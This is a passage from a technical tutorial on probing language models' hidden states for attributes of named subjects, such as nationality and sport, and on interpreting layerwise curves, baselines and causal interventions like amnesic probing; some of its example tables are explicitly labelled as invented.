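| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.467 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

A high $R^2$ for world places doesn't prove that the model represents latitude. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model's hidden states might only have a separate direction for each country. A probe could then learn each country's latitude from its training labels, weight that country's direction by it, and place every town at the centre of its country.

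To test whether the model represents location itself, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time when training the probe. For each entity, they measured error as the share of other entities whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing gives an error of 0.5. Leaving out countries raised the 7B model's error from 0.071 to 0.170. The probe got the relative positions of the held-out countries roughly right, but not their absolute positions. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model does represent location. For historical figures, leaving out a century hardly changed the error (0.129 to 0.133).

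Holding out whole groups also helps to test probes for people. A probe trained to predict birthplace latitude may have learned nationality instead, and leaving whole countries out of the training data would help to show this. The method is less good at detecting whether a probe relies on cues in the names. First names go in and out of fashion, for instance, so a probe could use the name alone to place a figure from a held-out century between the centuries on either side.

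Prompting for the location or date made little difference to these scores, which fits the advice to use a neutral prompt. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the scores noticeably, so a prefix should be short and ordinary.

### When a nonlinear probe does better

In Gurnee and Tegmark's table, the MLP never beats the linear probe by more than 0.02, and on several datasets it does worse. An MLP can imitate any linear function almost exactly, so when it does worse, the cause is the training or the limited data. An MLP's score is therefore not an upper limit on what a state contains, and a small gap between the probes could mean that the MLP needed more data.

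Theory gives a reason to expect linear probes to work for facts about people. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* proves that a one-layer transformer can store each subject's attributes as a sum of vectors, one for each relation. The number of dimensions needed grows only with the number of relations times the logarithm of the number of subjects. If a large model's subject representation is a similar sum, a linear probe can pick out the nationality part and ignore the rest. The proof covers a toy task with random facts, so it shows only that storing attributes this way would be efficient.

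A nonlinear probe (here an MLP) is worth adding when a linear probe fails on an attribute, such as nationality, that the model states correctly. If the MLP then succeeds on people outside its training set, nationality can be recovered from the state. The model may have encoded it in a nonlinear form, or the MLP may be computing it from other information in the state.

Someone with the surname Lee is probably Korean if their first name is Korean, but probably not if it is Harper. A linear probe has to add up the evidence from the two names separately, whereas an MLP can learn how they combine. If an MLP has the same advantage over a linear probe on the raw embeddings of the name's tokens, there's no reason to attribute it to the model's layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise preferring simple probes and checking the result carefully when only an MLP succeeds, in their survey of interpretability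 research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

For dates, another option is to keep the probe linear in the state but have it predict functions of the year instead of the year itself. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reuses Gurnee and Tegmark's data on 29,503 songs, films and books, and fits smooth functions of the release year that a linear map can predict from Llama 2-7B's states at layer 16. This method suits a model that encodes time along a curve, because a straight-line fit to the year would miss part of the structure.

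### Athletes' sports in Pythia 2.8B

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a series of posts on how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They warn that filtering for correct answers also lets in lucky guesses. If the model picked one of the three sports at random for 1,000 athletes it had never heard of, it would be right for about 333 of them. They meant the 50% threshold to reduce the number of lucky guesses.

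They read the sport from the last token of the name in two ways. The first was an ordinary logistic regression, which reached good test accuracy by layer 6. The second was a three-class linear classifier built from the model's own weights, which needed no training. They had found that one attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the name and passes it to the output, so they multiplied that head's matrices by the output head's rows for the three sports. Accuracy was 98% when this classifier replaced all of the model's later processing of the name, and already about 90% on states from layer 6.

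A probe built from the model's weights can't memorise its labels, and it reads the state the same way a component of the model does. But someone first has to find the right attention head, which took considerable analysis for this one relation. The DeepMind researchers found it quicker to train a probe and used one for much of the project.

In a later post, the Google DeepMind team trained a new probe for each layer to predict the sport of athletes whose names had two tokens. They trained on 80% of the names and tested on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits because the small dataset made the results noisy. A probe on the sum of the name's token embeddings, before the model had retrieved any facts about the athlete, was right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, so names contain some information even about sport, where they seem uninformative.

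### Information and ease of extraction

In the technical sense of information, layer 6 has no more information about the sport than layer 2, even though a probe can recover the sport more accurately from layer 6.

Let $A$ be the attribute, $N$ the name and $X^{\ell}$ the subject representation at layer $\ell$, with a fixed prompt. The mutual information $I(A;N)$ is the number of bits by which knowing the name reduces our uncertainty about the attribute. Since the model's parameters are fixed, the state is a function of the name, and a function of the name can't tell us more about the attribute than the name itself:

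$$I(A; X^{\ell}) \le I(A; N)$$

The data-processing inequality implies that a representation computed from a subject's name can't carry more information about an attribute than the name does. The model's parameters hold facts that the name doesn't spell out, but they are the same for every subject. They determine how the network transforms a name, and the transformation can make the attribute easier for a probe to read without adding information about it.

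The state at the subject's last token can gain information in the first few layers, while attention brings in the earlier tokens of the name. Once that state distinguishes the full name from all others, it can gain no more information.

The DeepMind researchers gave Pythia only the athletes' names and replaced the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, so that no further information could arrive from other tokens. Each later state then depended only on the state entering layer 2, from which a linear readout recovers the sport poorly. Yet the weight-based probe still reached 85% at layer 6, and up to 94% with more layers. All of that improvement came from MLPs converting information already present into a form that a linear probe can read.

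Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, used the same inequality to criticise the preference for simple probes. We can't compute the information in a state directly, but any probe $q$ gives a lower bound:

$$I(A;X) \ge H(A) - H_q(A \mid X)$$

$H(A)$ is the uncertainty about the attribute before seeing the state, and $H_q(A \mid X)$ is the probe's average error in bits on new examples. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so if the aim is to measure information, one should use the best probe available, however complex.

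They also recognized that a perfect probe would give the same result at every layer that distinguishes the names, and that this result would describe people and their names, not the model. They concluded that probing research should instead define and measure how easily a property can be extracted. I think layerwise comparisons should be read this way too. This again gives a reason to limit the probe, because a deliberately weak probe succeeds only where the model has already done most of the computation needed to extract the property.

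### Description length as a measure of ease

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract a property by counting the bits needed to send its labels to someone who already has the hidden states. If nationality is easy to read from the states, a probe learns the rule from a few examples, and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

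Their online code is the simpler of two versions. Divide the $n$ people into blocks that end at $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. Send the first block without using the states, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label. Then train a probe $p_{\theta_1}$ on that block and use it to encode the second, train a new probe on both and use it to encode the third, and so on:

$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

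If each person appears only once in the data, each probe encodes labels only for people it hasn't trained on, so the measure automatically splits the data by person. Here is an invented example with 3,200 people and 20 countries.

| People | Layer 4, bits per label | Layer 12, bits per label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–100 | 4.32 | 4.32 |
| 101–200 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 201–400 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 401–800 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
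| 801–1,600 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 1,601–3,200 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Total | 4,972 bits | 4,322 bits |

With enough training data, probes on the two layers reach the same final score, but the code is 13% shorter at layer 12 because the probe needs fewer examples there.

Voita and Titov tested description length on ELMo, a language model from 2018, by probing for parts of speech and for random tags that they assigned to each word. At the lowest layer, an MLP probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). Description length was greater for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173 kilobits), as expected, because a probe has to memorise random tags word by word. But name cues can also produce a short description length, because a surname that reliably indicates a country is easy to learn from. Description length therefore needs the same baselines as accuracy.

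### Controls for a nationality probe

A text classifier that uses only the spelling of the name is a more demanding baseline than the constant guess. *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names* (2026) trains several such classifiers on 99 nationalities, including a support vector machine and character-level neural networks, and compares them with prompted language models. The language models would make a poor baseline because they may have learned about the person during training. Pretrained text encoders carry some of the same risk, so a classifier trained from scratch on names is safer.

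A probe on the average of the name's token embeddings shows how well the attribute can be predicted from the model's input alone. The average is a fairer comparison than the layer-0 state at the last-subject position, which contains nothing about the first name. A probe on a copy of the model with random weights shows how much of the accuracy comes from the architecture mixing the name's tokens together.

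Random labels test how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. They then subtracted accuracy on these labels from accuracy on the real ones to get selectivity. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe and an MLP did equally well on the real task, but the MLP was far better at memorising:

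| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

For people, this design has to assign the random labels to something that different people share, such as the last token of the surname. The probe can predict a random label in the test set only if the labelled item also occurs in the training set, and a split by person leaves no one in both. If each person got their own random nationality, the probe could do no better than chance on the test set, and selectivity would just be accuracy minus chance. With labels assigned by surname, everyone called Davis gets the same random country, and the control measures how well the probe can memorise the labels of surnames and apply them to new people.

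A stricter control shuffles the labels only among examples that share the same cue. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control because its probes could score well just by detecting a state's position in the text. It shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe can still learn each position's success rate but nothing about individual states. For nationality, one could group people by the country that the text classifier predicts from their names and shuffle the true nationalities within each group.

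Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a legitimate part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops sharply when the probe reads an untrained model, so it depends on the representation as well as the probe. Selectivity can therefore rise between layers because word identity becomes harder to read. Hewitt and Liang saw this in ELMo, where the first layer gave higher accuracy than the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). For names, both accuracy and selectivity belong in the results, because a rise in selectivity alone doesn't show that the model has retrieved more facts.

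### From 82% accuracy to a smaller claim

All the numbers in this example are invented. The test set has 800 people, 320 of them American, and the probe reads layer 12.

| Readout | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "American" | 40% | 5% |
| Linear probe, random country for each surname | 46% | 14% |
| Linear probe, untrained model | 55% | 31% |
| Linear probe, average token embedding | 61% | 40% |
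| Linear probe, labels shuffled within name groups | 63% | 45% |
| Text classifier, name only | 66% | 49% |
| Linear probe, real labels | 82% | 70% |

The probe is 42 points more accurate than a constant guess. Its selectivity is $82 - 46 = 36$ points, so memorised surnames can't explain most of its success. To judge whether 46% is high, suppose that 240 of the test people share the last token of their surname with someone in training. A probe that memorised surnames perfectly would get all of those 240 right and 40% of the other 560, for a total of 58%.

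The gain over the name-only classifier is much smaller, at $82 - 66 = 16$ points, or 21 in balanced accuracy. Selectivity does not reflect this because the probe can use the link between names and countries when trained on the real labels, but not when a name such as "Nakamura" is given a random label.

The text classifier gets 272 of the 800 people wrong, and the probe gets 156 of these right. The probe also gets 28 people wrong whom the text classifier gets right, so its net gain is 128 people, or 16 points. The 95% margin of error on this difference is about 3 points, so sampling error doesn't explain it. The probe on token embeddings gets only 54 of the same 272 people right, so these are the cases where the model's layers have most clearly added something.

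Even so, they may not have added facts about the people. The text classifier was trained on 2,400 names and the language model on far more, so the language model may be better at guessing countries from names. Training the text classifier on a much larger list of names would narrow that advantage, but the people whose citizenship differs from the one their name suggests are again the better test.

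The gain also measures how much easier it is to extract nationality from the state than from the name, not how much information the state adds. The name contains at least as much information about nationality as the state does, so an ideal text classifier with unlimited data would match or beat the probe. Imperfect probes limit such comparisons. Pimentel and colleagues measured how much more BERT, a language model from 2018, revealed about parts of speech than simple word vectors did. The true gain in their setup can't be below zero, but because their probes were imperfect, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages and negative in the rest.

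### Check which state a probe reads

A paper's title doesn't always make clear whether its probe measures the subject representation. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) fits a penalised logistic regression to nationality, much like the one described here, but its input is the hidden state averaged over all tokens of an academic text written under a persona. It chooses the layer by cross-validation on 216 texts and tests the probe only once on the other 54, which is good practice. The result concerns how a persona's nationality shows up in a text, and doesn't establish whether a model retrieves Miles Davis's nationality when it reads his name.

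The same caution applies to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026), whose probes also predict the relation, such as "child" or "constellation", instead of its value. Popovič and Färber probed three Llama 3 models and Qwen3 4B at the position just before the answer. They trained each probe on five examples of each of five relations, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

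| Input to the probe | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention output, all heads added together | 86.8% | 75.1% |
| Attention output, heads kept separate | 91.1% | 89.7% |
| Only what came from the subject's last token, heads added together | 59.9% | 59.6% |
| Only what came from the subject's last token, heads kept separate | 64.6% | 65.3% |

The last two rows come closest to the subject representation, but they contain only what attention heads copied from it after the model had read the rest of the prompt. The scores are well above chance, perhaps because the type of subject narrows down the relation. For example, a star is far more likely than a person to have a constellation. When Popovič and Färber used all 16 relations, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 99% on "constellation" but only 40% on "part of".

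Neither result replaces probing the state at the end of the name. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark and the Google DeepMind team each trained probes on that state and tested them on names left out of training.

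## Drawing and reading layerwise curves

A layerwise curve plots a readout's score against layer. Such curves are the usual evidence for claims like "the model has retrieved the nationality by layer 10". Their shape depends on the model, but also on how the experimenter fitted the readout at each layer and which baseline they compared the score with.

### One readout per layer, with equal tuning

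We need to fit a separate probe at each layer. If we train a probe at layer 12 and apply it to layer 6, a low score may mean only that the two layers encode nationality along different directions.

Every layer also needs the same training and test people, the same penalty strengths to choose from and the same limit on training steps. Hidden states differ in scale between layers, so unless they are standardised, a penalty that suits layer 12 may be far too strong for layer 2 and make the curve rise later than it should. For an LRE, $\beta$ should be chosen from the same options at every layer. Vocabulary projection has nothing to tune, but it still favours late layers.

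*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) shows how small choices can bias the comparison. Its preliminary runs probed every fourth layer, so the best layer was chosen from more candidates in deeper models. The probe for each cross-validation fold also started from the previous fold's solution, which had been trained on words in the new fold's test set. The final version probes twelve evenly spaced layers in every model and starts each probe from zero. In one comparison, accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +0.4 points per task. These changes are small, but some of the differences people interpret in layerwise curves are no larger.

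To compare models of different sizes, researchers usually plot relative depth, $\ell/L$, which puts both layer 8 of 32 and layer 12 of 48 at 25%. This works well if a process takes a fixed share of the layers. But joining the two tokens of "Miles Davis" might take the same two or three layers in any model, in which case the curves would line up by layer number instead. Plotting the curves both ways takes little extra work.

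### Onset, peak and decline in an invented example

Let $A_\ell$ be the score at layer $\ell$ and $B_\ell$ the baseline, which may be the same at every layer. The gain is $G_\ell = A_\ell - B_\ell$. One reasonable definition of onset is the first layer that reaches half of the maximum gain:

$$\ell_{\text{onset}} = \min\left\{\ell : G_\ell \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\max_k G_k\right\}$$

The peak is the layer with the largest gain. The decline is the part of that gain which has disappeared by the last layer.

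The following accuracies are invented. They extend the earlier nationality example, with 20 countries and 800 test people, to a model with 32 layers.

| Layer | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 24% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 44% |
| 6 | 53% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 12 | 70% |
| 16 | 71% |
| 20 | 70% |
| 24 | 68% |
| 28 | 63% |
| 32 | 57% |

With a constant guess as the baseline, the maximum gain is $71 - 5 = 66$ points. Half of that is 33, so the onset is the first layer to reach $5 + 33 = 38$%, which is layer 4. The onset is later with other baselines.

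| Baseline | Baseline score | Score needed for onset | Onset | Gain remaining at layer 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "American" | 5% | 38% | Layer 4 | 79% |
| Same probe at layer 0 | 24% | 47.5% | Layer 6 | 70% |
| Average token embedding | 40% | 55.5% | Layer 8 | 55% |
| Text classifier, name only | 49% | 60% | Layer 10 | 36% |

The same twelve scores can be read as showing an onset anywhere from layer 4 to layer 10. The decline looks mild when the scores are compared with a constant guess, but almost two thirds of the gain over the text classifier is gone by the last layer.

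For a claim about retrieving facts, the text classifier is the best of these baselines. The layer-0 baseline is less suitable because it leaves out the first name, and part of the rise from 24% comes from attention bringing that name in. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) does centre its curves on the layer-0 score. In Gemma-2-2B, the score of its reasoning probe falls below that baseline between layers 6 and 14 and recovers at layer 15. A dip like this means that the property is harder to read with a linear probe at those layers. The later recovery suggests that the model had not lost the information, unless another token supplied it again.

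The peak in the example is layer 16, but layers 12 and 20 are within a point of it, so it would be more accurate to report a plateau from layer 12 to layer 20. Choosing the best layer on the test data also inflates its score, because that layer may have scored highest partly by chance. To measure this inflation, *Character Information in Language Models* chose the layer for each test fold using only the other folds. Choosing the layer on the test data instead gave scores 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points higher, depending on the task.

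Some papers summarise a whole curve by its centre of mass, the average layer weighted by accuracy. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) reports this measure, scaled from 0 to 1, alongside peak accuracy and peak depth. A flat curve has a centre of mass of 0.5, so a high chance level pulls every result towards the middle. I would instead weight layers by their gains over the text classifier, with negative gains set to zero. For the invented curve, using every fourth layer, this changes the centre of mass from 0.55 to 0.60.

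### Intervals for the curve and its onset

An onset needs a confidence interval, just as an accuracy does. In the comparison with the text classifier, layer 8 falls one point short of the required score, but the onset could easily be layer 8. With 800 people, the standard error of an ordinary accuracy near 60% is about 1.7 points, and balanced accuracy is usually noisier because a country with five people counts as much as one with 320.

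The bootstrap handles this by resampling people:

1. Draw 800 people from the test set with replacement. If someone appears under several prompts, keep all of that person's rows together.
2. Recompute the score at every layer, and the baseline, on this one sample.
3. Find the onset and the peak.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

Treating two prompts about Miles Davis as independent examples would make the interval too narrow. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* resamples test items within each class, which makes sense for nationality too, because otherwise a sample might contain nobody from a small country. Using the same sample for all layers also gives an interval for the difference between two layers. That difference can be reliable even when the layers' separate intervals overlap, because many of the same people are hard to classify at both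 layers.

This procedure keeps the trained probes fixed, so it captures only the variation that comes from the choice of test people. Repeating the analysis with different training and test splits shows how much the curve depends on the training set.

### How thresholds and layer spacing move the onset

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) trained probes on five Qwen2.5 models to predict, from the last token of a question, whether the model's sampled answers would disagree. Such disagreement is a property of the question, not an attribute of a subject, but measuring its onset raises the same problems.

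Their first rule defined onset as the first depth at which the probe's AUROC reached 0.65. (AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) They tested five depths and found onsets at only three of them, 25%, 50% and 75%. Onset was 13.6 points of depth earlier for factual questions than for reasoning problems, with an interval from 2.3 to 27.3. Removing two reasoning results with an onset at 75% cut the difference to 6.1 points.

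They then tested 21 depths and required two consecutive depths to reach 0.65, so that one lucky score couldn't set the onset. The difference grew to 21.3 points, with an interval from 9.7 to 33.1. They designed this second test after seeing the first result, so it is weaker evidence than the interval suggests.

For factual questions, nine of the eleven onsets fell at 5% depth, the first or second layer. But in nine of the eleven cases, the probe at its onset did no better than a classifier that saw only which words the question contained. For example, on questions about popular entities, the probe of the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 0.787 at layer 1 and 0.925 at its peak, while the word classifier scored 0.791. If the onset must instead reach half of the probe's maximum gain over the word classifier, the threshold here is 0.858, which rules out layer 1. This rule moves the onset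 later in ten of the eleven cases.

A fixed threshold of 0.65 therefore mostly detected information in the wording. Ghosh and colleagues also required probes at the embedding layer to score close to 0.5, and dropped a case that reached 0.634. That check works because their last token carries nothing specific to the question before the first layer. A probe at the last-subject position would fail the check even if nothing were wrong, since "Nakamura" already suggests a country at layer 0.

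### Why different readouts rise at different layers

Curves for the attributes rate, a probe and an LRE can rise at different layers of the same model. Suppose an early MLP adds a direction $u$ to the state at every hockey player's name. A probe can use $u$ immediately, even if no later layer uses it. An LRE can use $u$ only if later layers turn it into the answer "hockey" in much the same way for different athletes. The attributes rate relies on vocabulary projection, which will not show "hockey" until some layer adds a component along the output head's direction for that word.

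A rise in the probe curve shows that the attribute has become easy to separate with labelled examples. A rise in the LRE curve shows that the rest of the model's response to the attribute is approximately linear, and a rise in the attributes rate shows that words about the subject have moved up the output head's ranking.

Apart from the final normalization, an LRE and a vocabulary projection are both linear functions of the state, so a linear probe with unlimited training data could match either of them. For the same attribute and the same people, the probe's curve should therefore rise at the same layer as theirs or earlier. If the LRE's curve rises first, the probe probably had too few training examples, which is likely for attributes such as a person's mother.

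The attributes rate pools all kinds of words, so it doesn't fit into this order, and the rank of a single attribute's token is a better curve to compare with that of a probe or an LRE.

GPT-J provides a rough example. Hernandez and colleagues edited athletes' sports most successfully with an LRE at layer 6 of 28. In the tokens that Geva and colleagues published for Mark Messier, "hockey" is absent at layer 13 and present at layer 17. This is one athlete and an incomplete list of tokens, but we would expect such a gap if the later layers can use the sport well before the output head can decode it.

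The curves also fall for different reasons. An LRE curve must fall by the last layer, whatever the subject representation contains. The LRE predicts the state $o$ at the end of the prompt from the state $s$ at the name. After the last layer, no attention remains to carry anything from one position to the other, so

$$J = \frac{\partial o}{\partial s} = 0$$

The map then returns the constant $b$ for every subject, and its faithfulness drops to that of a constant guess. Faithfulness can start to fall much earlier, once attention has copied the information needed for the answer. So a falling LRE curve shows that later layers no longer use the subject's state, which may still hold the attribute, whereas a falling probe curve shows that the attribute has become harder to extract from that state.

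The layer where a curve peaks also depends on which token states the readout uses. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 mostly small models on 13 datasets. The best layer was in the early part of the model in 61.1% of runs that averaged the states of all tokens, but in the late part in 66.8% of runs that read only a special token that many encoder models use to represent the whole text. A general claim that "middle layers are best" is therefore weak evidence about the last-subject position unless it has been tested there.

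### Which sublayers produce the rise

A curve shows where a score rises but not which components cause it. Geva and colleagues tested this with a knockout in GPT-2 XL. At the last-subject position, they set the outputs of ten consecutive MLP sublayers to zero:

$$m_i^{\ell'} = 0 \quad\text{for}\quad \ell' = \ell, \dots, \min(\ell + 9, L)$$

They let the rest of the model run and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of 48. They repeated this with different starting layers $\ell$, and did the same for attention sublayers. Removing early MLP sublayers lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention sublayers lowered it by less than 30%. If the rate started near 50%, an 88% fall leaves about 6%, not far above the 4.1% they found for the mean of the name's token embeddings. They saw similar trends when they measured the rate at other layers, and in GPT-J at layer 22.

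Geva and colleagues projected vectors from individual MLP sublayers, and some of these vectors support this result. At layer 4, a vector that contributed strongly to the model's representation of the composer Leonard Bernstein gave the words "violin", "opera" and "composer".

The experiment is good evidence that GPT-2 XL needs its early MLPs to produce an attribute-rich state at layer 40, but it doesn't show that those ten sublayers write 88% of the attributes. Suppose the MLP at layer 4 encodes that Messier is a hockey player along a direction the output head can't read, and this causes the MLP at layer 15 to add "NHL" and "Canucks". Removing the MLPs in layers 1 to 10 would eliminate both words, even though layer 15 wrote them. Any knockout changes the input to later sublayers, so the measured loss includes attributes they no longer add. For the same reason, the losses from MLPs and attention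 don't have to add up to 100%.

Setting outputs to zero also creates states unlike those the model saw in training. Zeroing ten sublayers removes their average contribution as well as whatever they add for a particular person, and the remaining layers may work badly on the result. Replacing each output with its average over many subjects would keep the average contribution and remove only what is specific to Messier. If the attributes rate still fell by a similar amount, unusual inputs would be a much less likely explanation for the drop.

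A block of ten layers is also too coarse to show which layers matter. In a separate experiment, Geva and colleagues copied early states into the inputs of later attention sublayers and counted how often attention extracted the right answer. For words outside the subject, using the state after the first layer instead of the embedding raised the rate from 5% to 59%. They also report a major increase from the first layer at the subject's position. Much of the effect of a block that starts at layer 1 may therefore come from that layer alone. Smaller blocks would help to check this, but they can miss a process that several layers share. When Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the relation words in GPT-2 XL, doing so in a single layer had no significant effect, but doing so across more layers did.

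Hochman and colleagues give a further reason not to treat ten adjacent layers as one unit. For each fact, they searched Llama 3.1 8B for a small set of layers that could process the subject's tokens and still lead to the correct answer. The sets contained 5.9 layers on average, counting the embedding layer, and a third of them skipped at least one layer. In 80.1% of cases, a second set also worked. So even if removing some layers has little effect, the model may use those layers in a normal run and may rely on others only when they are removed.

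The depth of the backup also depended on what filled the skipped layers. The second set finished at layer 13.9 on average when Hochman and colleagues used another subject's states, and at layer 17.7 when they used the subject's own earlier state. They suggest that conflicting information from another subject forces the model to compute the attribute earlier. Researchers should therefore always report what replaced the missing output in a knockout experiment.

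### A decline in the chemical elements, read at another position

Probe curves often rise and then fall. *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) reports this pattern for taste, pitch, colour and emotion, with the structure of each domain weak in early layers, clearest in middle layers and weaker again in late ones. The paper also cites earlier work on the periodic table, which is closer to the study of facts about named subjects.

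That work, from February 2025, examined how Llama models represent 50 chemical elements, using prompts such as "In the periodic table of elements, the group of Mg is". At each layer, linear regressions predicted properties including atomic number, atomic mass, group and period. When the prompt asked for one property, the researchers could still decode others that it hadn't mentioned. Decoding these unmentioned properties was most accurate in the middle layers and became less accurate in later ones.

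They also fitted linear maps from the states for a prompt about one property to the states for a prompt about another. In Llama 3.1 70B, the fit was good in the earliest layers, which they attribute to the prompts' shared wording. The fit then worsened, improved in the middle layers and worsened again near the end. They conclude that the middle layers represent related properties together and the later layers separate them for the answer.

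The probes read the state at "is", the last token of the prompt, rather than at the name of the element. By the late layers, that state has to produce the group of magnesium, so magnesium's atomic mass is no longer needed there. The state at the end of a name, such as "Davis" in "Miles Davis plays the", can't depend on the question, because the question comes after it. It may still become harder to decode in late layers as it turns into a prediction of the next word, but the decline at "is" doesn't show that it does.

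The properties of elements are also unusually closely related. Atomic mass rises almost in step with atomic number, so a probe for mass can succeed by reading the atomic number that the prompt asked for. Group is a better test, because it repeats across the periodic table and a linear probe can't easily derive it from atomic number. Similarly, a probe for a person's native language can succeed by reading their nationality.

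To test subject representations, one would fit probes for the same attribute at the subject's name and at the end of the prompt, then plot the two curves together. The name should come before the question so that the question can't affect the state at the name. In the elements prompts, "group" comes before "Mg" and could already affect the state there. If the nationality curve declined at the end of a question about instruments but stayed level at "Davis", the decline would reflect how the model prepares its answer, not a change in the subject representation.

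## Testing whether the model uses what can be decoded

A layerwise curve shows where a readout can recover an attribute, but only a causal test, also called an intervention, can show whether the model's answer depends on that attribute.

A probe might read Miles Davis's nationality at "Davis" in layer 12 even though no later layer uses what it reads. One possible reason is that attention copied the nationality to the end of the prompt several layers earlier, while the original stayed in the running sum of layer outputs. Later layers may also read nationality along different directions from the probe's. Predicting the next word may not require the nationality, as in "Miles Davis plays the". Or the probe may be reading something that correlates with nationality, such as the language of the name.

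Other studies have also found layers where a probe can decode an attribute but patching it has little or no effect. In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) found that a probe on Llama 3.3 70B decoded a dialogue partner's expertise best at layer 8 of 80. Patching in a different expertise level at that layer had 1% of its full effect on a last-layer probe, compared with 86% at layer 36. In the vision transformer studied in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, a probe on the token that summarises the image decodes the object count with over 90% accuracy in the middle layers, but patching that token changes the model's answer only in the final layers.

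Interventions differ in how precisely they target one attribute. The least precise replaces everything the layers have added to the subject's representation, while the most precise changes one attribute and includes a check that the others stay the same.

### Replacing the subject's state with an earlier one

If the model relies on attributes that its layers add to the subject's representation, it should do worse when its later layers receive only an early version of that representation. Geva and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 XL.

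1. Run the prompt and store the states at all of the subject's tokens after an early layer. They used layers 1, 5, 10 and 20, and the embeddings.
2. Run the prompt again, and give every later attention sublayer the stored states in place of the current ones.
3. Look for an extraction event, which occurs when an attention sublayer's output at the final position, projected onto the vocabulary, has the model's answer as its top token.

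In ordinary runs, 68.2% of queries had at least one extraction event. Using early subject states lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%, while using states of the other words from the first layer onwards had a weaker effect.

The attributes that attention extracted ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's projection, so attention does more than copy the subject's top-ranked token to the end of the prompt.

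The replacement removes everything that the layers have added, including the combination of "Miles" and "Davis" into one person. A lower extraction rate shows that the model depends on some of this processing, but not that it depends on an encoding of "trumpet". The rate may also fall partly because late attention sublayers are given a kind of vector they otherwise never receive at that depth.

When Geva and colleagues blocked all attention to the subject, 30.2% of queries still had an extraction event, perhaps because some heads promote common answers to the relation regardless of the subject. An extraction event also isn't the same as a correct answer, since MLP sublayers can supply the attribute too. The final answer is therefore worth recording as well, as Hochman and colleagues did when they froze the subject's states in Llama 3.1 8B.

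Two further replacements make the result more specific. Replacing Davis's state with another trumpeter's should leave the answer about his instrument unchanged, while replacing it with a guitarist's should change the answer to "guitar".

### Erasing the attribute

A more targeted test removes only the information a probe can decode. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* using iterative nullspace projection. For nationality, it would work as follows.

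1. Train a linear probe on the hidden states. Its weight matrix $W$ has one row per country.
2. Remove the directions the probe uses by multiplying each state by $P = I - W^{+}W$, where $W^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. This gives $WPx = 0$ for every state $x$, so the probe's scores no longer depend on the person.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common country. Elazar and colleagues stopped within one percentage point of that level.
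4. Put the projected states back into the model and measure how much its answers suffer.

Repeating the removal matters because several sets of directions can carry the same attribute. But each round also removes other information, so the experiment needs two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other restores the erased label by attaching a vector for the correct class to each state and fine-tuning the later layers. If performance recovers, the loss of that label can account for the drop. Elazar and colleagues call this second control selectivity, which is different from Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity.

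The experiment tested six linguistic properties in the last layer of BERT, whose states have 768 dimensions. The table's last three columns give the model's accuracy at predicting words, which is high because the words were visible in the input.

| Property | Probe (majority guess) | Directions removed | Words, no change | Words, random removal | Words, erasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
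| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 94.1% | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 89.7% | 61.9% |
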